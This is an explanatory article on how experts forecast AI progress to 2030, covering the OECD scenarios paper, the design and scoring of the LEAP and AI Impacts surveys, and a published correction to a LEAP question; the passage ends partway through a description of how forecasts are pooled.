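# Expert confidence in forecasts of AI progress to 2030

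## What the experts said, and what low confidence means

Expert forecasts of AI progress are specialists' judgements about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date. Governments want them because laws, schools and power grids take years to change, and AI may be very different by the time a change takes effect. Researchers collect the forecasts through interviews, surveys and forecasting tournaments. Experts differ a good deal in what they expect and how confident they are.

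For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consulted a group of such specialists and reported that they had "high uncertainty and low confidence" in their ability to predict the rate of progress to 2030 and beyond. Hobbs and colleagues work for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic and social policy. The OECD published this as a working paper on 3 February 2026, so the opinions are the authors' own and not the official view of the organisation or its members.

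The reported low confidence could mean that each expert is unsure what will happen, that the experts disagree with one another, or that people who make such forecasts are often wrong. A group can have any of these problems without the others. For example, nine people may each be certain but contradict one another, or they may all share the same doubt. Which of these problems the OECD found depends on what it asked.

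### The interviews and the review

The authors interviewed nine people chosen for their deep knowledge of computer science or robotics: Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping University), Hiroshi Ishiguro (Osaka University), Nick Jennings (Loughborough University), Susan Leavy (University College Dublin), Gopal Ramchurn (University of Southampton), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), Jonas Sandbrink (the AI Security Institute, a British government body) and Álvaro Soto (Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile). Eight are listed with university posts and none with a post at an AI company. Five work at European institutions.

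An annex to the paper lists eight open questions. The interviewers asked about

- the interviewee's main uncertainties over the best AI systems of 2030;
- the peak performance the interviewee expected systems to reach reliably by then;
- how much human interaction that performance would require;
- what the best systems would still be unable to do reliably;
- how capable the most general single system, or network of systems, would be;
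- the evidence for and against these expectations;
- whether different capabilities would improve together or at different rates;
- when, if ever, AI systems with little or no human input would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities.

Only the last question calls for a date, and none calls for a probability, a numerical range or a rating of the interviewee's own confidence. "Low confidence" is therefore the authors' summary of how nine people talked while answering other questions. The first question is also worded as if the interviewee has uncertainties to report, which may have drawn out more doubt than a neutral opening would have.

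After the interviews, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, a standing panel announced in July 2023, reviewed the proposed scenarios, and the authors refined them in response. The panel is much larger than the group of interviewees, with more than 65 members in June 2024 (OECD, 2024). However, its members commented on a draft without voting on it, and the authors don't report how many held each view.

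The panel had also seen similar scenarios before. At its March 2025 meeting, co-chair Michael Schönstein proposed four levels of future AI capability: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative one (OECD, 2025). Members agreed that these covered the range of plausible futures, but they questioned the proposed target year of 2035 and asked for attention to nearer dates, including 2030. The plan then was to assess how likely each scenario was, which the 2026 paper does not do. Stuart Russell, another of the panel's three co-chairs, led the discussion and is also one of the nine interviewees. The interviews and the review agree that a wide range of futures is plausible, but they are not independent sources for that view.

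The same caution applies to the second International AI Safety Report, which appears to confirm the OECD paper but is not fully independent of it. The report, the work of more than 100 experts, came out on the same day as the paper. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), its writers also held that progress to 2030 could plateau, slow, remain steady or accelerate dramatically. However, the OECD describes its paper as a contribution to the report, and Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the report's writing team for their input.

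### Four scenarios for 2030

A scenario is a description of a possible future that planners use to test their plans, with or without a probability attached. The OECD gives no probabilities for its four scenarios. It made them concrete using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The starting figures come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of known length. For software engineering, the OECD started with a time horizon of 137 minutes at a 50% success rate, doubling every seven months, and then adjusted that trend differently for each scenario.

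| Scenario | The best AI systems in 2030 | Assumed trend | Software time horizon in mid-2030 (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025: quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and dependent on detailed prompting and review | Levels off at twice the starting length | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-scoped tasks of hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days |
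| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks in digital settings, within bounds that people set | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to people on most or all cognitive tasks; robots still mostly behind | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before | More than a month |

Each day in the last column means 24 hours of work, because the authors count a month as 43,830 minutes, the full length of a calendar month. So 24 days is 576 hours of work, which would take a person on a forty-hour week about fourteen weeks.

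The time horizons are illustrations, and some of them are fragile. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up in the fastest scenario relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the trend would reach that scenario in 2027 with a speed-up of 30% per doubling, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with none. The plateau in the slowest scenario is about four hours, only slightly above the 217 minutes they report elsewhere in the paper for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

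A second measure covers abilities that software tasks don't test. The OECD rates AI systems from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation, with 5 being roughly human level. It rated the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on every ability. If progress stalls, the scores stay there. If it slows, language reaches 4 and everything else stays at 3 or below. In the fastest scenario, systems reach 5 on seven of the abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots and physical handling. The OECD also describes variants in which abilities improve unevenly, such as a "Forgetful AI" that improves in most respects but hardly at all in memory and learning. It adds a superintelligence variant in which systems surpass people in almost every area.

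### What the interviewees expected

The performance that interviewees themselves expected in 2030 matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios. That is a fairly wide range, since the paper's software figures give the second scenario a time horizon twelve times as long as the first. The wording leaves it unclear whether the range reflects disagreement, with some interviewees expecting the slower path and others the faster one, or each person's uncertainty, with individual interviewees describing something in between.

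Hobbs and colleagues describe the interviewees' views as highly heterogeneous. All the interviewees thought a wide range of scenarios was plausible. For some, that range included the fastest scenario or even superintelligence by 2030, and for some it included a halt in AI progress. Others doubted that AI would reach or surpass human abilities even over decades. Some expected fairly slow progress to 2030 but still thought that AI systems would reach the level of the fastest scenario in later decades.

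The interviewees had more definite things to say about which abilities would improve first. They expected faster progress in four areas:

- mathematics, programming and structured reasoning, where the tasks are well defined and good training data exist;
- AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer with some autonomy;
- specialist knowledge, including narrow models for scientific discovery;
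- the combination of text, images, video and sensor data in one system.

The experts expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-range planning, and a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning. They also expected slower progress in open-ended or highly social work, where errors compound and results are hard to check, and in general problem-solving outside narrow fields such as mathematics. They added that fast progress in any of these areas remained plausible.

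The experts were more confident in ranking abilities by how soon they would improve than in saying when a particular ability would arrive. The authors report low confidence about this timing and about the overall rate of progress. They attribute the low confidence to the speed of recent innovation, doubt about whether its recent drivers will keep working, and developments that nobody has yet thought of.

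### What the interviews leave out

Nine interviews can establish that some well-informed people hold a view, but not how common it is among AI researchers, and the authors don't claim otherwise. They also don't report how many of the nine gave each answer. They write of "some" experts and "others", and "some" could mean two people or six.

Hobbs and colleagues chose the interviewees for their technical knowledge and do not mention a record of accurate forecasting as a criterion. Technical knowledge helps explain what makes robotics harder than mathematics. It is less useful for judging the overall pace of progress, which Hobbs and colleagues say also depends on investment, energy supply, regulation and public opinion.

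The interviewees had no scale for rating their confidence, so "low" has no fixed meaning. By contrast, the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes ratings from 0 to 10 for how far governments could mitigate a given AI risk, with the bottom, middle and top of the scale defined in words. In 2024 the OECD also prepared an experimental exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to obtain probabilities for future benefits and risks of AI. It planned to compare the experts' figures with those of superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate forecasts who need not know much about AI. The OECD published no such figures for the 2030 scenarios.

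"Plausible" is just as vague. Experts may call a scenario plausible whether they give it one chance in fifty or one in three. When nine people call a wide range of scenarios plausible, they have ruled little out, but they have not said that the scenarios are about equally likely.

The authors analysed AI capabilities using information available up to October 2025, and they do not say when they held the interviews. "Today's level", the level at which progress might stall, means the level of autumn 2025. The authors did not have evidence of what AI systems have done since then, and presumably the interviewees didn't either.

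### Probability, range and confidence

The terms forecasters use are easiest to follow with an invented example. Suppose a researcher asks two experts, Ines and Paul, how long a software task can be for the best AI system of mid-2030 to have a 50% chance of completing it. Length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do the task.

A probability is a number from 0% to 100% that measures how strongly someone expects an event. Ines gives a 60% probability that the answer will be above 100 hours. If she means it, she should be equally happy with a bet that wins a prize if the answer is above 100 hours and a bet that wins the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 60 of the 100 balls are red.

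Ines's median forecast is 200 hours, meaning she thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below that value. The median expert is the one in the middle when experts are ranked by their median forecasts. If five experts give median forecasts of 20, 90, 200, 300 and 5,000 hours, the median expert's forecast is 200 hours. That figure matches Ines's by coincidence, and it does not show how unsure any of the five is.

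A quantile is a value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. Ines's 25% quantile, or 25th percentile, is 50 hours, so she sees a 25% chance of a lower figure. Her 75% quantile is 800 hours. The range between the two, called the interquartile range, holds the middle half of her distribution. She therefore sees a 50% chance that the outcome will land between 50 and 800 hours. The width of a range like this measures within-forecaster uncertainty.

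Paul's median forecast is 20 hours, and his interquartile range is 15 to 30. He is much less uncertain than Ines, and their medians differ by a factor of ten. That difference is between-forecaster disagreement, which can vary independently of how uncertain each forecaster is. Two people who both gave Ines's answers would be very unsure and in complete agreement. Researchers often average a group's probabilities into a pooled distribution. Paul gives only a 2% probability to a figure above 100 hours, and averaging this with Ines's probability gives 31%, which neither of them believes. A pooled distribution may be wide because the experts are unsure, because they disagree, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the pooled curve alone.

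Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Ines gives 50% ranges for twenty different quantities and ten of the outcomes fall inside, her ranges are well calibrated. If only five do, her ranges were probably too narrow, a fault that psychologists call overprecision. A single outcome shows very little about calibration. A result of 1,000 hours in 2030 would lie outside her range, but she gave that a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

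Stated confidence is what an expert says, in words or on a scale, about how far others can rely on the forecast. It is easy to confuse with probability, and it is the only one of these quantities that the OECD authors report at all directly.

Suppose Ines has examined a coin and thrown it thousands of times. She gives heads a probability of 50% on the next throw, and she has high confidence in that figure. Now suppose she must predict whether a new kind of device, which she knows nothing about, will pass a test. Any underlying pass rate between 0% and 100% seems equally likely to her, so her probability that it passes the first test is also 50%, but she has low confidence in that figure.

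New evidence affects the two estimates differently. After five heads in a row, Ines still gives the coin a 50% chance of heads. For the device, her initial assumption that every pass rate is equally likely leads to Laplace's rule of succession: after *s* passes in *n* tests, the probability of a pass on the next test is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 1/2 before any tests and 6/7, or about 86%, after five passes in five tests. An expert who gives a 50% probability to some AI milestone by 2030 and adds that her confidence is low may mean that next year's results could move her estimate to 20% or to 80%.

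A numerical range does not capture stated confidence either. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of ten minutes, the interquartile range for its time of decay is about 4 to 20 minutes. That range is wide, but physicists have complete confidence in it because they understand the random process behind it. A forecaster can also give a narrow range with low confidence. She might extend the seven-month doubling trend to mid-2030, arrive at 24 days, put a narrow band around it for measurement error, and then say that she would not bet much on the trend lasting that long.

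One can object that if she doubts the trend, her range should already be wide enough to reflect that doubt, without a separate warning. This seems right as advice to forecasters, but it doesn't help with a yes-or-no event, where 50% is still 50% however weak its basis. Nor does it let a listener convert a spoken "low confidence" into a range, because the listener can't know whether the speaker's forecast already accounts for the doubt. The nine interviewees might have given ranges as wide as Ines's or as narrow as Paul's. To find out, someone has to ask experts for quantiles, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done repeatedly since June 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey.

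## How experts are chosen and questioned

Anyone who surveys experts about AI has to decide whom to invite, what to do about people who don't reply, how to word the questions, how to determine later what happened, and how to pay for good answers. Each decision can shift the results. The LEAP survey is a useful case to follow from start to finish because its designers have published most of the details. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's design and its first three waves, which covered AI progress in general, AI in science, and the adoption of AI. A new wave follows roughly every month, and the researchers plan to continue for at least three years.

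### The list of people invited

No register of AI experts exists, so whoever draws up the list also decides who counts as one. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They looked in four fields:

- computer science, where they took the most-cited authors on AI and the lead authors of top-reviewed papers at two leading conferences;
- economics, where they took the most-cited authors on AI and technological change, members of a standing panel of US economists and, later, people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI;
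- industry, where they took named contributors to leading AI models and a random selection of technical staff at heavily funded AI companies;
- policy, where they took a random selection of research staff at think tanks that work on AI.

They added the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI. Respondents could also recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should limit the tendency to recommend like-minded friends. The recommendations led to 172 more invitations.

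To get enough replies, the researchers extended their first list from 1,773 people to 4,013.

| Field in which the researchers found them | First list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

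After people enrolled, the researchers regrouped them by current job. The full panel has 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. That is more than the 280 in the table, perhaps because it includes people whom others recommended. Depending on the count used, about 7% or 8% of the extended list took part. Superforecasters were much more likely to take part. The researchers report inviting 67, and 60 are on the panel. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

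The panel is senior. More than half of its computer scientists and nearly four-fifths of its economists are professors, and 20 of its industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. It also leans towards North America, where 60% of the people on the first list live. Like the OECD, LEAP selected its experts for their standing in their fields, not for a record of accurate forecasts.

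### Who answers, and what reweighting can correct

A low response rate skews a survey's results mainly when people's opinions affect whether they answer. Someone who expects AI to transform society within a few years, for example, may be more willing to fill in a monthly survey about it than someone who thinks the subject is overblown.

Murphy and colleagues didn't know the opinions of people who didn't take part, but they could look up some facts about them. Respondents were similar to the full group of people invited in several respects. For example, 50% of respondents had more than ten years' experience in their field, compared with 56% of those invited. Other differences were larger. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of top AI labs made up 18%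 of those invited but 8% of respondents.

The researchers defined ties to Effective Altruism broadly, to include anyone who endorses the movement, has had funding connected with it, or works mainly on AI safety or global catastrophic risks. Many of these people have thought hard about advanced AI, and they may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

Reweighting counts some respondents' answers more heavily than others' so that the sample better resembles the people invited. Correcting only for ties to Effective Altruism would give each respondent with those ties a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else a weight of 86/72, or about 1.19. Correcting only for lab employment would give each lab employee a weight of 18/8, or 2.25, and everyone else a weight of about 0.89.

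Correcting one imbalance disturbs the others, because the same person may be young, American and employed by a lab. Pollsters handle this with raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the weights settle. LEAP adjusts for age, experience, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab. It also gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. After raking in the first wave, people tied to Effective Altruism had 12% of the weight and lab staff had 16%.

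Weighting barely changed the forecasts. For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the median forecast with and without weights, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the forecasts, which measures their spread. Among experts, the median difference was zero in all three waves, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that the surplus of people tied to Effective Altruism does not drive LEAP's main results, but weaker evidence that the panel represents everyone invited. Reweighting can change a result only when the groups affected have different opinions, and opinions rarely differed much across LEAP's four fields. The corrections may also have cancelled out. If people tied to Effective Altruism and lab staff both expect fast progress, halving the weight of the first group while doubling that of the second would leave the median forecast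 roughly unchanged.

Reweighting also can't correct for differences in opinion between people who answer and people who don't that are unrelated to the listed characteristics. If the lab researchers who expect the fastest progress are too busy to answer, giving more than double weight to the lab staff who do answer won't recover the missing opinions. Weights can't add people who were never on the list either. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

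Experts also drop out of the panel. The number completing a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, and by another 4% from the second to the third. Of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves, 264 had completed both the first wave and the eighth by May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If people who expect little from AI drop out sooner, the panel's average forecast will rise even if nobody changes their mind. The institute guards against this by tracking changes only among people who answered both of the surveys being compared.

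### A much larger sample

For the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote in October 2023 to every researcher it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Under this rule, the organisers did not have to judge who was prominent enough, and outsiders can check who qualified. But it leaves out economists, policy specialists and any company researchers who don't publish at those venues.

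About 20,000 researchers received an invitation and 2,778 answered. In *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, puts the response rate at 15% and argues that this is normal or high for such a large mailing to specialists. Her team offered $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would have less reason to join or stay away.

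The team then looked for signs that the respondents were unusual:

- Few people left partway. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any.
- Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. They expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad, but were only about a tenth of the people invited.
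- People whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They expected human-level AI earlier than others did, so a perfectly balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety.

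Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to answer the survey, and that some other researchers refuse because of their opinions. Her best evidence that this hardly matters is that respondents who had thought little about the subject put the median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the same as the whole group. This is reassuring about the extinction figure, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates are equally unaffected.

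The AI Impacts sample is eight times the size of LEAP's, which reduces the role of chance but does not correct for any bias from the 85% of invited experts who declined. LEAP has a lower response rate, but its median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues warn that the AI Impacts respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

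### Questions, outcomes and prizes

LEAP panellists give a probability for yes-or-no events. They usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for quantities, such as the best score on a test of difficult mathematics, and they give a single number for some questions. They also write down their reasons, and experts averaged 92 words per answer.

Experts receive background information with each question and, where possible, past figures. This saves time but can also steer their answers. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, panellists saw a starting value of 2%. A later version of the paper behind that value gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, and panellists might have forecast more if they had seen the higher starting value. Murphy and colleagues note that giving everyone the same background also makes their answers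 less independent.

LEAP publishes each question with the rule for establishing what happened, so that forecasts can be scored. The researchers prefer to use published data or an independent study. Where neither exists, panellists will estimate the true value on the due date, and their combined estimate will count as the outcome. For future waves, the researchers are considering methods that score people against other panellists' answers.

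Careful rules don't remove all ambiguity. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI use in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways. They kept another that asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. Panellists with high forecasts tended to read "substantially assist" broadly and those with low forecasts narrowly, so some of their apparent disagreement about AI was about what the phrase meant.

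Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 for each of twelve surveys. Superforecasters get half as much, although the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert. Members of the public get $8 a survey. Extra prizes are given for accurate forecasts and for the best written reasons. The researchers removed two experts and 35 members of the public for rushing, because they had averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per reason.

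AI Impacts paid its $50 regardless of how accurate the forecasts were. LEAP calculates its accuracy prizes with proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give people their best expected score when they report what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ines, the invented expert from the previous section, thinks an event has a 60% chance. If she reports 60%, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 90% to sound decisive, her expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

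The rule for quantiles penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. For a 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit the outcome falls below the forecast and 0.25 for each unit it lands above. If Ines raises her forecast by one unit, her penalty rises by 0.75 when the outcome is lower and falls by 0.25 when it is higher. These effects balance when 0.75 × *P* = 0.25 × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a lower outcome. The solution is *P* = 25%, so the balance point is the 25% quantile she was supposed to report.

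Prizes can weaken this incentive if they go only to the best few performers, because a bold forecast then has a better chance of winning than a cautious one. The prospect of an accuracy prize is also a weaker incentive on questions with later due dates, because nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 shows how much wording can affect forecasts. Some respondents forecast when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when labour would be fully automatable, meaning machines could do the work of every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047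 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

A gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know its cause. The questions differed in other ways too. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents forecast when AI could take over four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise may have made them think of difficult cases.

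Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The survey assigned question variants at random, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

The format of a question matters even when the event stays the same. Surveys can name years and ask for probabilities, or name probabilities and ask for years. Half of the AI Impacts respondents gave the chance of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

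Respondents' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was asked. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached a 50% chance after 34 years, or 2057 counting from 2023. Those who were given probabilities and asked for years reached it after 17 years, or 2040. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers, so a person who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

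Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in their earlier surveys. A likely reason is that people without a firm date in mind look for hints in the question, and a mention of 50 years suggests that the event could be a long way off. Neither format is clearly better, so combining them is reasonable. But readers who see only 2047 won't know that a change of format moved the date by 17 years.

The published dates also depend on how the researchers combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged all the curves, so 2047 is the midpoint of the averaged curve, not the median expert's own date. The 2116 date depends especially on the curves because it is 93 years after the survey, while the questions that named years usually went no more than 50 years ahead. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the task and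 occupation answers in a single forecast. This avoids picking whichever date suits an argument, but it hides the disagreement between the two sets of answers, which is one of the survey's most informative results.

### What the 2050 date for AGI leaves out

In LEAP's eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that equals people across a wide range of work. It reported in a heading that most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050, but the question was more complicated than the heading.

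Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The median answers on timing were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 therefore applies only to futures in which the panel agrees that AGI has arrived this century. An expert who gives exactly these median answers has an overall probability of agreement of 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% × 75%). Her overall probability reaches 50% some time between those years.

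The definition is also demanding. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but not book editors would not meet it. An expert could therefore expect AI to transform most office work by 2032 and still, without contradiction, give 2050 as the date for such a system.

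The panel must also agree that the technology has arrived, which it could do years late or, if mistaken, too early. The researchers have committed to at least three years of surveys, so panellists asked about the rest of the century must imagine a panel that may no longer exist by then.

The date looks very close to the 2047 that AI Impacts reported for HLMI, but this is partly a coincidence because the questions are about different things.

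| | HLMI (AI Impacts, 2023) | Full automation of labour (AI Impacts, 2023) | AGI (LEAP, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much as human labour |
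| What has to happen | It becomes feasible | It becomes feasible | A system is on sale and most of the panel agree that it is AGI |
| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | None stated | Agreement comes before 2100 |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2116 | 2050 |

LEAP asked for years rather than for probabilities by given years, and asking for years produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. The institute's summary also defines AGI inconsistently. A footnote describes AGI as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and it doesn't mention cost. Someone who relied on the footnote would report a different forecast from someone who relied on the main text.

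### The three-scenario question

A question in LEAP's first wave led to a more serious misunderstanding, this time in the report itself. The question described three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI systems match or surpass the best humans in most fields. The question then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

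On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. These figures are forecasts of how the panel would vote, but the first release of the paper, on 10 November 2025, presented them as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios themselves.

Yarrow Bouchard objected within days in an online forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard first pointed out that the summary left out the words "best matching". Panellists were choosing the nearest of three descriptions, so a vote for rapid progress would not mean that everything in the rapid scenario had come true. On 20 November Bouchard added the more basic objection that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of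 the vote could put the candidate's chance of winning at 70% or 90%, depending on how sure the forecaster is.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal took up the point with the institute, and by 2 December it had corrected the paper. The new text said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), set out how the authors had mixed up three different questions:

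- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that rapid progress will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose rapid progress?

LEAP asked experts what share of panelists would choose each scenario for AI progress. A footnote in the first release instead described a question about which scenario would be the most common choice, and the main text reported the answers as if they were the likelihood of rapid progress.

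The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if progress is not. On average, she expects a share of 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. LEAP's scoring rule for single-number answers penalises the square of the error, so answering 41% also gives her the best expected score. Under a rule that penalised the size of the error rather than its square, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

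If a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose it if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't, then the overall share she expects is *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Her probability is therefore *p* = (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). LEAP did not ask for *a* or *b*, so an expected share of 23% could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 4% chance (with *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%) or a 33% chance (with *a* at 70% and *b* at zero). The expected share equals the probability for every value of *p* only if the whole panel is sure to judge correctly.

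Some panellists probably also answered a different question from the one written. The question ran to three and a half pages, including its scenario descriptions, and did not repeat at the end what panellists had to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said that he had misread it. As titotal argues, if the authors confused the three questions, many panellists probably did too. In that case, correcting the report's wording doesn't fully fix the result, because some answers may have been probabilities and others shares of the vote.

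The correction did not address Bouchard's other complaint, that the slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The OECD's slowest scenario leaves AI much as it was in 2025. A LEAP panellist who expects a standstill has no better choice than "slow". Labelling so much progress as slow may also make people think faster progress is normal.

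One LEAP author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Murphy and colleagues' first release described the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels, so people who read the summary could understand "slow" differently from people who read the question.

Bouchard also cited an earlier survey by the institute to show how much the form of a question can change the answers. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The LEAP author answered that this was mainly a problem of measuring very small probabilities. That reply seems fair, since the average answers to the scenario question were between 20% and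 50%.

The institute asked such an indirect question because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, whereas a vote of the panel gives a definite result that researchers can use to score forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, also argued that panellists who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make useful forecasts of how others will vote. He added that the paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one of 18 questions did not affect them much.

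titotal accepted that the rest of the report might well stand, but considered this one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole and the one that readers were most likely to quote. The remedy titotal proposed is to ask panellists directly how likely each scenario is, and then to ask separately how the panel will vote. Researchers could score the forecasts of the vote, and readers would have the experts' own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress.

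## How the spread of expert forecasts is measured

For most quantities, LEAP panellists give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecast, because a single number from each expert would show how much the experts differ but not how unsure each of them is. Murphy and colleagues use these percentiles to separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters, and to work out how much each adds to the overall spread.

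### From three answers to a pooled distribution

Three percentiles don't fully specify an expert's forecast. Suppose an expert forecasts the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and gives 9%, 18% and 28%. She thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the share will exceed 28%, but she hasn't said whether it might then be closer to 35% or 90%. The researchers need her complete distribution to calculate a variance, so they fit one to her answers and then combine it with everyone else's.

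1. They check the answers. They drop a forecast if its percentiles are out of order, and they move impossible values to the nearest possible one. For example, an AI system had already scored 19% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, so they raise any lower forecast of the best score to 19%. These checks change or remove fewer than 1% of forecasts.
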